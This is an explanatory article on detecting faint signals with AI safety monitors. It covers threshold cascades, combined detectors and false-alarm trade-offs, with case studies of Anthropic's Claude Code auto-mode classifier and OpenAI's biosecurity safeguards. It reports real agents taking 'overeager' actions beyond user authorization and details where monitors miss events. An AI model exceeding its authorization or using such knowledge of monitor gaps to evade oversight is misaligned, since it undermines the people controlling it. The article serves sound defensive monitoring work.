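# Detecting weak signals with AI monitors: threshold cascades, combined detectors and false alarms

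## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

An AI monitor reads another AI system's inputs, outputs and actions, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Companies run monitors on chat assistants and coding agents, which handle more material than any human staff could read. Nearly all of it is harmless, and the signs of trouble can be faint, so operators tend to use several detectors. How many faint cases they catch depends a good deal on how they combine the detectors' scores. Signal detection theory, the part of statistics that deals with yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, provides the tools for working this out.

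Take a single monitor that watches a coding assistant. It gives every action (a file edit, a command, a download) a score from 0 to 100, higher meaning more suspicious. Suppose harmless actions average 30, with a standard deviation of 10, because plenty of legitimate work looks a bit odd. Harmful actions average 40 and scatter just as widely. The operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an action. Here is what happens to 10,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones:

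| Threshold | False alarms (of 10,000) | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | Harmful actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 5,000 | 84 | 16 |
| 40 | 1,587 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 228 | 16 | 84 |
| 60 | 13 | 2 | 98 |

The monitor is the same in every row. Raising the threshold removes false alarms and adds misses, and no setting does well on both. The monitor's detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags.

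### The Gaussian model

The numbers above follow the equal-variance Gaussian model, the simplest version of the theory. It assumes that the scores of harmless cases and events each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation, so only the averages differ. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"). For the coding monitor, d' is (40 − 30)/10 = 1.

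To get the error rates, measure each score in standard deviations above the harmless average. Harmless cases then centre on 0 and events centre on d'. Put the threshold at z, and write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A harmless case causes a false alarm when its noise alone exceeds z. An event starts from d', so the monitor flags it when its noise exceeds z − d', and because the bell curve is symmetric the probability of that is Φ(d' − z). Hence:

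false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z)

detection rate = Φ(d' − z)

The operator usually fixes the false-positive rate first, because someone has to review the alarms, and this rate determines z. A rate of 1% gives z = 2.33. With d' = 1, the detection rate is then Φ(1 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.33), or about 9%. With d' = 3, it is Φ(0.67), or about 75%, roughly eight times as high.

The separation can also be calculated from the two rates measured at a single threshold: d' = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This distinguishes a detector that discriminates well from one that just raises alarms readily. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates the difference with two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly accepts 16% of new faces. The other recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. d' is about 2 for both, so their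 memories are equally good by this measure. Their average accuracy on old and new faces differs, at 84% and 74%, because the second person answers "seen it" more readily.

Language models show the same split. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated a refusal as an alarm and an unsafe request as the event, and ran 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit instructions also shifted the threshold. Its average distance from the midpoint between the two distributions fell from 0.51 under vague instructions to 0.36 under explicit ones with a fallback rule, while d' stayed about the same, at 2.36 and 2.41. The kind of prompt changed d'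 somewhat, from 2.25 under prompts about evidence to 2.46 under prompts to answer, but the choice of model affected it far more.

Many AI monitors are themselves prompted language models, so telling one to be more suspicious probably mostly produces more alarms, both true and false. The evidence for this is limited, because the experiment concerned refusals and the three frontier models in it saw only 28 to 30 requests each. Some settings that look like thresholds also do not behave like them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, over 168,000 trials with three models. Raising it changed both the threshold and how well the models told right answers from wrong ones, whereas the analogy with human experiments suggested that only the threshold would shift.

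### ROC curves and the area under them

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal) as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. If the scores carry no information, the curve follows the diagonal. Better detectors have curves that bow towards the top left corner. In the Gaussian model, d' determines the whole curve, and changing the threshold only moves the monitor to a different point on it.

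The statistics behind the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve are older than its name. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson worked out the best decision rule for a fixed false-alarm rate. The word "receiver" came from radar engineers in the Second World War. After the war, radar and sonar operators still had to pick weak signals out of clutter, and the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people do it (Acoustics Today, 2015). Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall developed the mathematics of ideal detectors there, and Spike Tanner, David Green and John Swets applied it to human perception (Acoustics Today, 2021). Green and Swets published the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. ROC analysis spread to diagnostic medicine over the following decades and is now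 routine in machine learning.

People who compare detectors often summarize the curve by the area under it, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the Gaussian model, the AUC equals Φ(d'/√2). The next table lists the AUC with the detection rates at four false-positive rates.

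| d' | Area | Detected at 10% | Detected at 5% | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 91% | 75% | 46% |

A detector with an area of 0.92 under its ROC curve can still miss about six events in seven at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which a busy monitor may well need. The area doesn't reflect this because it gives every false-positive rate equal weight, including rates of 40% or 70%, at which nobody would run an alarm. If an operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, only the first hundredth of the plot's width is relevant, and that strip can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

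When two detectors' curves cross, the detector with the larger area under its curve can catch fewer events at low false-positive rates. Suppose a general detector has d' = 1 for every event, and a specialist detects a single pattern that appears in 30% of events. The pattern raises the specialist's score by four standard deviations, but the specialist cannot distinguish the other 70% of events from harmless cases. Its curve rises steeply to about 30% detection, then runs as a shallow straight line to the top right corner. The general detector's curve rises more slowly at first, but overtakes the specialist's at a false-positive rate just under 9% and stays above it from there. The areas are 0.76 for the general detector and 0.65 for the specialist. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the specialist catches 29% of events and the general detector 9%.

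Real monitors also do better or worse than their area would suggest. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examined activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it runs. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined a probe with text features had an area of 0.957. It caught 64% of the events at a threshold meant to keep false positives under 5%. Because Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, it had to be very cautious, and the false-positive rate on the test was only 0.7%. A Gaussian detector with the same area would catch about 48% of events at that rate, so this monitor performs better at low false-positive rates than its area implies.

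On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent may obey instructions planted in its tool results, Gao found the reverse. One probe had an area of 0.92 but caught none of 38 events at the 5% setting. The comparison is imperfect because the area measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while each of the 38 events covers up to ten attempts, and the sample is small. Even so, a Gaussian detector with that area would catch nearly half of all events at a false-positive rate of 2%.

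Gao also trained a monitor for a third task, predicting refusals, on only the part of the curve below 10% false positives. The area under the curve fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the detection rate at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This is one measured case in which the area and the useful detection rate moved in opposite directions. It is weak support for training monitors this way, because the run was exploratory and used test data that Gao had already inspected, and a version aimed at 5% did worse than the original (57% against 72%).

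### The likelihood ratio and the best possible rule

So far the score has been a given. Whether some other use of the same evidence would do better is a question about the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if the event is present than if it is absent. Suppose the coding monitor sees only what kind of action the assistant takes, with these invented frequencies:

| Action | Among harmless actions | Among harmful actions | Likelihood ratio |
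| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting logs | 1% | 13% | 13 |
| Changing permissions | 3% | 15% | 5 |
| Large download | 6% | 12% | 2 |
| Routine edit | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |

If the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 4%, the best choice is flagging log deletions and permission changes, which catches 13% + 15% = 28% of harmful actions. Flagging log deletions and a random half of the large downloads also has a 4% false-positive rate but catches only 19%.

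By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging every observation whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff k gives the highest possible detection rate for a given false-positive rate, provided k is set to produce exactly that false-positive rate.

The reason is that flagging an observation adds its probability among harmless cases to the false-positive rate and its probability among events to the detection rate. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so the best rule flags the observations with the highest ratios first and works down until it reaches the allowed false-positive rate. Neyman and Pearson's proof compares this rule with any other that has the same false-positive rate. Once we set aside the observations that both rules flag, those left on each list have the same total probability, q, among harmless cases. The observations flagged only by the likelihood-ratio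 rule have ratios of at least k, so their total probability among events is at least k times q. Those flagged only by the other rule have ratios of at most k, so their total probability among events is at most k times q. The other rule therefore cannot catch more events.

When scores are Gaussian with equal variance, the lemma doesn't change how one runs a single detector. A score x standard deviations above the harmless average has a likelihood ratio of exp(d'x − d'²/2), which rises with x, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. If scores vary more for events than for harmless cases, a very low score can also point to an event, and a single cutoff on the raw score is no longer quite the best rule. Wixted notes that measured curves often depart from the equal-variance shape.

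A test based on a sensible-looking statistic can miss more changes than the best test at the same false-alarm rate. The 1933 paper gives an example in which five measurements come from a source with a known average, and the test must detect that their spread has doubled. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best test, which measures spread around the known average, misses the change 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known average, misses it 49% of the time.

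The lemma assumes that both distributions are known, and it compares harmless cases with one specified kind of event. Neyman and Pearson pointed out that the best rule against one alternative may be a poor rule against another. Harmful actions come in many kinds, and nobody knows the true distribution of any of them, so people who build monitors have to estimate the likelihood ratio from examples. Neyman and Pearson also left the investigator to decide how many false alarms to accept, and compared this decision to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner.

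### Weak signals and rare ones

Weak signals and rare events are different, though people often confuse them. A weak signal, or low-signal event, leaves a trace in any single observation that is small compared with ordinary variation. In the Gaussian model, that means a small d'. A rare event has a low prevalence, meaning it makes up a small share of all cases. The formulas for the detection rate and the false-positive rate don't include prevalence, so it doesn't affect d', the ROC curve or the area under the curve. It does affect precision, the share of alarms that are real. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violence, gives a precision of roughly 70% for a tool with an area of 0.70 when half of all cases are positive, and roughly 10% when 3% are.

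A common event can still give a weak signal. If an assistant slightly shades half of its answers towards what the user already believes, each of those answers reads much like an honest one. A rare event can also be easy to recognise, such as an assistant wiping a company's database once in a million sessions, which would be obvious from the log.

In Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes, early cancerous lesions can be subtle enough for an endoscopist to overlook, and few of the patients under surveillance have one. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition for software that looks for these lesions, warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms at real-world prevalence. A coding monitor would face a similar problem if one code change in a hundred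 thousand contained a small deliberate flaw.

It can be hard to tell from the alarm record alone whether a behaviour is rare or its signs are too faint to detect. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents that grades what it finds by severity. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, in five months and tens of millions of agent runs, no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff. The empty top level could mean that such behaviour is absent or extremely rare, or that it occurs now and then but leaves too faint a trace for the monitor to detect. OpenAI adds that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring about strong signals, since those are the ones employees notice.

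When a signal is weak, a second or third detector can provide more evidence about each case. The observation is then a list of scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also applies to this list, so at a given false-positive rate, no way of combining the scores has a higher true-positive rate than a threshold on the likelihood ratio of the whole list. Operators mostly choose between two designs. A threshold cascade runs the detectors in sequence, and each later detector sees only the cases that the earlier ones passed on. A combined detector merges all the scores into one, usually by a weighted sum, and applies a single threshold to the result.

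## How a threshold cascade works

A threshold cascade usually puts a detector that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. In this example, stage 1 is the coding monitor described earlier, whose scores average 30 for harmless actions and 40 for harmful ones, with a threshold of 30. Stage 2 is a language model that reads the whole session and reasons about it, then gives its own score. It separates harmful actions from harmless ones better, with a d' of 2. The operator has set its threshold so that, if it read every action, it would flag 5% of the harmless ones and 64% of the harmful ones.

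Now the assistant deletes a log file. Stage 1 scores the deletion at 36, which is above the threshold, so the action goes to stage 2. If stage 2's score is also above its threshold, the cascade raises an alarm. If it isn't, the deletion goes ahead and stage 1's flag has no effect. If stage 1 had scored the deletion at 29, the cascade would have cleared it without sending it to stage 2.

This is what happens to 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful actions if the two detectors make their errors independently:

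| | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10,000 | 100 |
| After stage 1 | 5,000 | 84 |
| After stage 2 (alarms) | 250 | 54 |

The cascade misses 46 harmful actions. Stage 1 drops 16 of them, and stage 2 clears the other 30.

### Why the rates multiply

The probability that both stages flag an event is

P(both flag | event) = P(stage 1 flags | event) × P(stage 2 flags | event, and stage 1 flagged it)

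This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any two detectors. The last term is stage 2's detection rate on the events that reach it, which can differ from its detection rate on all events. The two rates are equal if the detectors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the event is present, one detector's errors say nothing about the other's. Write D₁ and D₂ for the detection rates of the two stages on all events, and F₁ and F₂ for their false-positive rates on all harmless cases. Under conditional independence,

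overall detection rate = D₁ × D₂

overall false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

In the example, the cascade's detection rate is 0.84 × 0.64 = 0.54 and its false alarm rate is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. Adding stage 2 therefore removes 95% of stage 1's false alarms but only 36% of its detections.

Without independence the products can be wrong, but the overall detection rate still can't exceed D₁, because stage 2 can catch only the events that reach it. In the example, a perfect stage 2 would catch 84 of the 100 harmful actions. Using a better model or a panel of experts at stage 2 would not recover the other 16, which never reach it. If the operator raised stage 1's threshold to 40, the maximum would drop to 50.

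The overall detection rate also can't exceed D₂, because an event only ends in an alarm if stage 2 flags it. The rate is lowest when the two detectors never miss the same event. Their misses then add up, and the overall rate is D₁ + D₂ − 1. In the example, the detection rate therefore lies between 48% and 64%, and by the same reasoning the false-positive rate lies between 0% and 5%. If the detectors tend to err on the same cases, both rates move towards the top of their ranges, so the cascade catches more events and raises more false alarms than the products of the individual rates would give.

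### Many stages in a row

The best-known early cascade is the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. It checks small windows of several sizes at every position in a photograph. Nearly all windows contain no face. The detector rejects most of them after a few simple brightness comparisons and uses more computation on the rest.

Suppose such a cascade has ten stages, and each stage passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows that reach it. The whole cascade then detects 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces. Its false-positive rate is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, so an image with 500,000 windows would produce about three false alarms.

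Multiplying these rates doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each rate is measured only on the windows that reach that stage. Viola and Jones trained each stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. A 30% false positive rate is harder to achieve on these non-faces than on random windows, so the later stages need more computation.

The detection rate at each stage has to be very high. Ten stages that each detect 95% of faces, instead of 99%, would keep only 60% of them. A stage that detects 99% at a false-positive rate of 30% has a d' of about 2.9, so a long cascade works when the signal is fairly strong at every stage. A detector with a d' of 1 has to flag 91% of harmless cases to detect 99% of events. Ten such stages, if independent, would catch 90% of events and raise false alarms on 38% of harmless cases.

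### What a cascade costs to run

Every case goes through stage 1, and only the escalated cases go through stage 2. If one run of stage 1 costs c₁ and one run of stage 2 costs c₂, then

expected cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂

where e is the escalated share. With p as the prevalence of events, e = p × D₁ + (1 − p) × F₁. When events are rare, the first term hardly matters and e is close to stage 1's false-positive rate. Operators therefore pay for stage 2 mostly to read harmless cases.

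In the example, stage 1 escalates 5,084 of 10,100 actions, or about 50%. If stage 1 costs 1 unit per action and stage 2 costs 20, the cascade costs an average of 1 + 0.503 × 20, or about 11 units per action, compared with 20 for running stage 2 on everything. The cascade is cheaper whenever c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per action of the two stages and e is the fraction of actions escalated. A cascade with a cheap filter can therefore cost more than running stage 2 on everything if the filter escalates nearly every action.

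Each further stage increases the average computation per case by its own computation times the share of cases that reach it. If 30% of windows without a face pass each stage, such a window goes through an average of about 1.4 of the ten stages (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …). The monitor also clears harmless cases sooner, which matters when it has to approve an action before the action runs.

### Two thresholds at stage 1

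In the basic design stage 2 can overrule stage 1 even when stage 1's score is extremely high. A common variant gives stage 1 two thresholds. The cascade clears cases below the lower one, flags cases above the upper one straight away, and escalates only the band between them. If the detectors are conditionally independent, the detection rate becomes

share of events above the upper threshold + share of events in the band × D₂

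and the false-positive rate has the same form, with harmless cases and F₂.

Suppose the coding monitor clears scores below 30 and flags scores above 60 without sending them to stage 2. About 2 of the 100 harmful actions score above 60, and stage 2 would have caught one of them anyway, so flagging them directly adds about one detection, along with 13 false alarms. Direct flagging has a larger effect when the signal at stage 1 is strong. With a d' of 3, half of the harmful actions would score above 60 and skip stage 2.

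The lower threshold still limits how many events the cascade can catch, since it misses every event that scores below it. The upper threshold sets a minimum false alarm rate, because the cascade flags the 0.13% of harmless actions that score above 60, however strict stage 2 is.

### Setting the thresholds together

Many pairs of thresholds give the same overall false-positive rate, but some catch far more events than others. The table below varies the two thresholds while keeping the overall rate at 2.5%, again assuming independence. In the cost column, a run of stage 1 counts as 1 unit and a run of stage 2 as 20.

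| Stage 1 false positives | Stage 2 false positives | Harmful actions reaching stage 2 | Harmful actions caught | Cost per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.1% | 97% | 54% | 17 |
| 50% | 5% | 84% | 54% | 11 |
| 25% | 10% | 63% | 48% | 6 |
| 10% | 25% | 39% | 35% | 3 |
| 5% | 50% | 26% | 25% | 2 |

Detection is highest when stage 1 flags about two-thirds of harmless actions. It barely changes between 50% and 80% but falls quickly below 50%. Setting stage 1 loose makes sense because stage 2 can clear a harmless action that stage 1 escalates, but nothing can recover a harmful action that stage 1 drops. The weaker detector also misses more events for each false alarm it avoids. The main reason to tighten stage 1 is cost. An operator who can't afford 11 units per action might accept 48% detection for 6 units.

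A pair of thresholds is the best one at a given overall false-positive rate when cutting false positives by another 1% loses the same percentage of detections at either stage. If the losses differ, the operator can tighten the stage where the loss is smaller, loosen the other, and catch more events with the same number of false alarms. In the row with 10% and 25%, a 1% cut loses about 0.56% of detections at stage 1 and about 0.14% at stage 2, so stage 1 is much too strict.

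With two stages, an operator can try many pairs of thresholds on labelled cases. With more stages, the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) addresses this problem for language models that answer questions. In its cascades, a small model answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a two-threshold rule. With a confidence threshold of 90%, for example, the small model answers if its probability of "yes" is above 90% or below 10%.

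They choose all the thresholds at once to minimize

error rate + λ × expected cost

where λ is the price the user puts on computation. At λ = 0 only errors count, and raising λ step by step traces the lowest error rate available at each level of spending. They don't assume that the models err independently. A large model makes more errors on the questions it receives than on questions in general, because the small model has already answered the easy ones. So they fit a statistical model of how each model's confidence depends on the confidence of the one before.

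For cascades of three or more models, this improved the area under the error–cost curve by 4.3% on average over Bayesian optimization, a standard search method, and by 2.0% over a fine grid search. With 30 or fewer training examples, the improvement over Bayesian optimization rose to 10.2%. The small-sample result is probably the most relevant to monitors, because labelled examples of real events are scarce. But these experiments counted wrong answers, whereas a version for alarms would need to weight misses and false alarms separately.

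### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, leaves the approvals to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates after each stage, so we can work out what stage 2 adds and loses.

Fixed rules first clear actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project directory, which the user can review through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its input is the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the output of its tools, which may contain planted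 instructions.

Stage 1 is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-token verdict. If the verdict is to block, stage 2 gets the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning. The system can reuse nearly all of stage 1's processing of the prompt, so the extra computation is mainly the reasoning itself. The fixed rules act as another stage that limits how much harm the system can catch, because a harmful edit inside the project directory never reaches the classifier.

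Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorized, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False positives (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
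| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 1 detects 93.4% of the overeager actions and the full pipeline detects 83%, so stage 2 keeps about 89% of the true flags (83/93.4). It keeps about 5% of the false ones (0.4/8.5). Of the 10,000 real calls, stage 1 would block about 850, and stage 2 cuts that to about 40. On the synthetic attempts, stage 2 keeps 96% of the true flags and clears 39 attempts that stage 1 had caught.

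Anthropic could also have cut false positives by making stage 1 stricter and leaving out stage 2. The Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of how well that would have worked. Stage 1's rates on the overeager actions imply a d' of about 2.9. A detector with that d' catches about 59% of events at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, while the two stages together catch 83%. For the synthetic attempts, the same calculation gives 79%, compared with a measured 94% for the two stages. So stage 2 seems to add evidence as well as being harder to trigger.

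The figures for overeager actions are uncertain because the sample has only 52 actions. The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Stage 1's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%) and may be an average over repeated runs. The estimate that stage 2 keeps 89% of true flags is based on the five or six actions it wrongly cleared.

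There are also two reasons to suspect that the miss rates are too low. Anthropic tuned stage 1 on the same 52 actions it used for the evaluation, so stage 1 may do worse on new ones. The 52 actions also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which presumably have the faintest signs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. Such mistakes may explain part of the loss at stage 2, since a model that reasons at length has more chances to find something that looks like permission. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but the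 losses from each change outweighed the gains.

A block disrupts the user's work fairly little. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a false positive usually means one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, the system ends the process instead. If false refusals were evenly spread, a session would reach 20 of them after about 235 harmless calls with stage 1 alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. A miss lets the action run. Anthropic accepts more misses in return for fewer interruptions, and recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise switch off permission checks. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

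### A first stage that checks only the topic

Both of Anthropic's stages check whether an action is dangerous, but the two stages of OpenAI's safeguard against biological misuse check different things. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier first checks whether a message is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which category of a threat taxonomy the content falls into and whether the user may see it.

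Having stage 1 flag every request about biology is a sensible way to keep the cascade's maximum detection rate high when signs of harm are faint. A request from someone planning an attack may read much like one from a vaccine researcher, but both are plainly about biology, so stage 1 can flag them easily and leave the harder distinction to stage 2. The drawback is that every ordinary biology question also goes to the reasoning model.

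OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In testing, its recall was 96.0% and its precision 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it escalated wasn't about biology. At these rates, the classifier escalates about 1.3 messages for every message about biology (0.960/0.737). If 2% of messages were about biology, 2.6% would go to the reasoning model.

On a set of difficult prompts, the reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. The system's detection rate can't be calculated by multiplying 0.960 by 0.838, which gives 80%, because the two figures come from different tests. OpenAI tested the classifier on material resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels for biology, and the reasoning model on borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. The 96.0% also refers to biology content in general. Dangerous requests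 could be easier to recognize as biology than average, or harder if the user disguises the topic.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused both models without testing them again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same design for cybersecurity, with a classifier that checks whether content concerns cybersecurity. According to the July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, the first stage for the two larger models, Sol and Terra, adds activation probes to the existing topic classifier. A flag from the classifier or any probe escalates the message, so the first stage misses a message only if all of them miss it. Two independent classifiers that each miss 4% of the messages they should flag would together miss 0.16%, but their combined false positive rate would be nearly the sum of their separate rates.

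The same card reports that the whole cascade had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on test sets that OpenAI made deliberately difficult. For biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts alone and 89.7% on the model's responses alone. The combined figure is presumably higher because the cascade can catch a conversation at either point. OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate with these figures, so they don't show how well the cascade separates conversations it should flag from those it shouldn't.

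An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, measured both kinds of error using BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on this test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. These results reflect both the model's own refusals and the monitors. The gap between 66% and OpenAI's 94.8% could come from different prompts or from different views of what a model should refuse.

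OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio found Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. In the Gaussian model, d' is about 2.7 for Sol and 2.6 for Astra. By this rough measure, most of the improvement in refusals came from a lower threshold for refusing, and the safeguards distinguished harmful requests from benign ones about as well as before.

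## How a combined detector works

A combined detector runs all its component detectors on every case and makes one decision at the end. Suppose three monitors now watch the coding assistant. One reads its commands, one reads the code it writes, and one reads its network traffic. Like the earlier coding monitor, each gives harmless actions an average score of 30, with a standard deviation of 10, and has a d' of 1. A single monitor needs a threshold of about 53 to keep false positives at 1%.

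The assistant runs a script that scores 49 for commands, 45 for code and 47 for network traffic. No single monitor would flag it. But a combined detector can take into account that a harmless action rarely gets three fairly high scores at once.

### Why evidence adds up

If the monitors are conditionally independent, the probability of these three scores occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. This holds for harmful and harmless actions alike, so the likelihood ratio of the whole set is also a product, L = L₁ × L₂ × L₃. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

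log L = log L₁ + log L₂ + log L₃

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this sum is the best rule.

A Gaussian score x standard deviations above the harmless average has a natural log likelihood ratio of d'x − d'²/2, which here is x − 0.5. For the script, this gives:

| Monitor | Score | Standard deviations above harmless average | Log likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
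| Commands | 49 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Code | 45 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Network traffic | 47 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Together | | | 3.6 | 37 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a single monitor's threshold is a log likelihood ratio of 1.83. The total varies more than its separate terms, so its threshold is higher, at 2.53. The script's total of 3.6 is well above that, and only about one harmless action in 600 scores that high. At this false-positive rate, the combined detector catches 28% of harmful actions, compared with 9% for each monitor alone.

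Low scores also count, as evidence that an action is harmless. An action that scores 55 for commands and 30 on the other two monitors has a total of 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The combined detector clears it, although the command monitor alone would have flagged it. Clearing it is reasonable if harmful actions tend to raise all three scores.

Adding up the scores suits harmful actions that leave faint traces in many places, but it can do badly when each action leaves one clear trace. Suppose every harmful action raises just one of the three scores, by three standard deviations, and is equally likely to affect any of them. The scores are no longer conditionally independent, because a harmful action with a high command score probably has ordinary code and network scores. The combined likelihood ratio is now the average of the three separate ratios, so it depends mostly on the largest one. The best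 rule is close to flagging any action that gets a very high score from at least one monitor. With an overall false-positive rate of 1%, this catches about 62% of harmful actions, while a threshold on the sum of the scores catches 28%.

### The square-root law

To see how much each extra detector helps, measure every score in standard deviations above the harmless average, and add the scores of n independent detectors with the same d'. The total averages 0 for harmless cases and n × d' for events. The variances of independent scores also add, so the total has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Dividing the distance between the averages by this standard deviation gives

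combined d' = n × d' / √n = √n × d'

The next table shows what this means at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detectors | Combined d' if each has 0.5 | Events caught | Combined d' if each has 1 | Events caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 9% | 2 | 37% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| 16 | 2 | 37% | 4 | 95% |

Sixteen detectors that are nearly useless alone can together match one decent detector, but each added detector helps less than the one before. Going from one detector to four doubles d', and doubling it again takes another twelve. These figures assume independent errors, and d' grows more slowly if the detectors tend to err on the same cases.

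### Choosing the weights

A plain sum is best only when the detectors are equally good. For Gaussian scores in general, let μ₁ be the list of average scores for events and μ₀ the list for harmless cases. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of each score's variance and of how each pair of scores varies together. If events and harmless cases have the same Σ, the squared terms in the log likelihood ratio cancel. This leaves a constant and a weighted sum of the scores, with weights

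w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

For uncorrelated scores, each weight is the difference in averages divided by the variance. The combined d' is then √(d'₁² + d'₂² + …), which reduces to the square-root law when all the detectors are equally good. If events and harmless cases have different covariance matrices, the squared terms remain, so a weighted sum is only an approximation.

For example, we can combine the command monitor, which has a d' of 1, with the language model reviewer from stage 2 of the cascade, which has a d' of 2. Suppose the reviewer's scores range from 0 to 1 and average 0.2 for harmless actions and 0.4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The command monitor's weight is 10/100 = 0.1 and the reviewer's is 0.2/0.01 = 20. The weights differ mostly because the scores are in different units. A rise of one standard deviation in the command monitor's score adds 1 to the total,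 while the same rise in the reviewer's score adds 2. The combined detector has a d' of √5, or 2.24, and catches 46% of harmful actions at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 37% for the reviewer alone.

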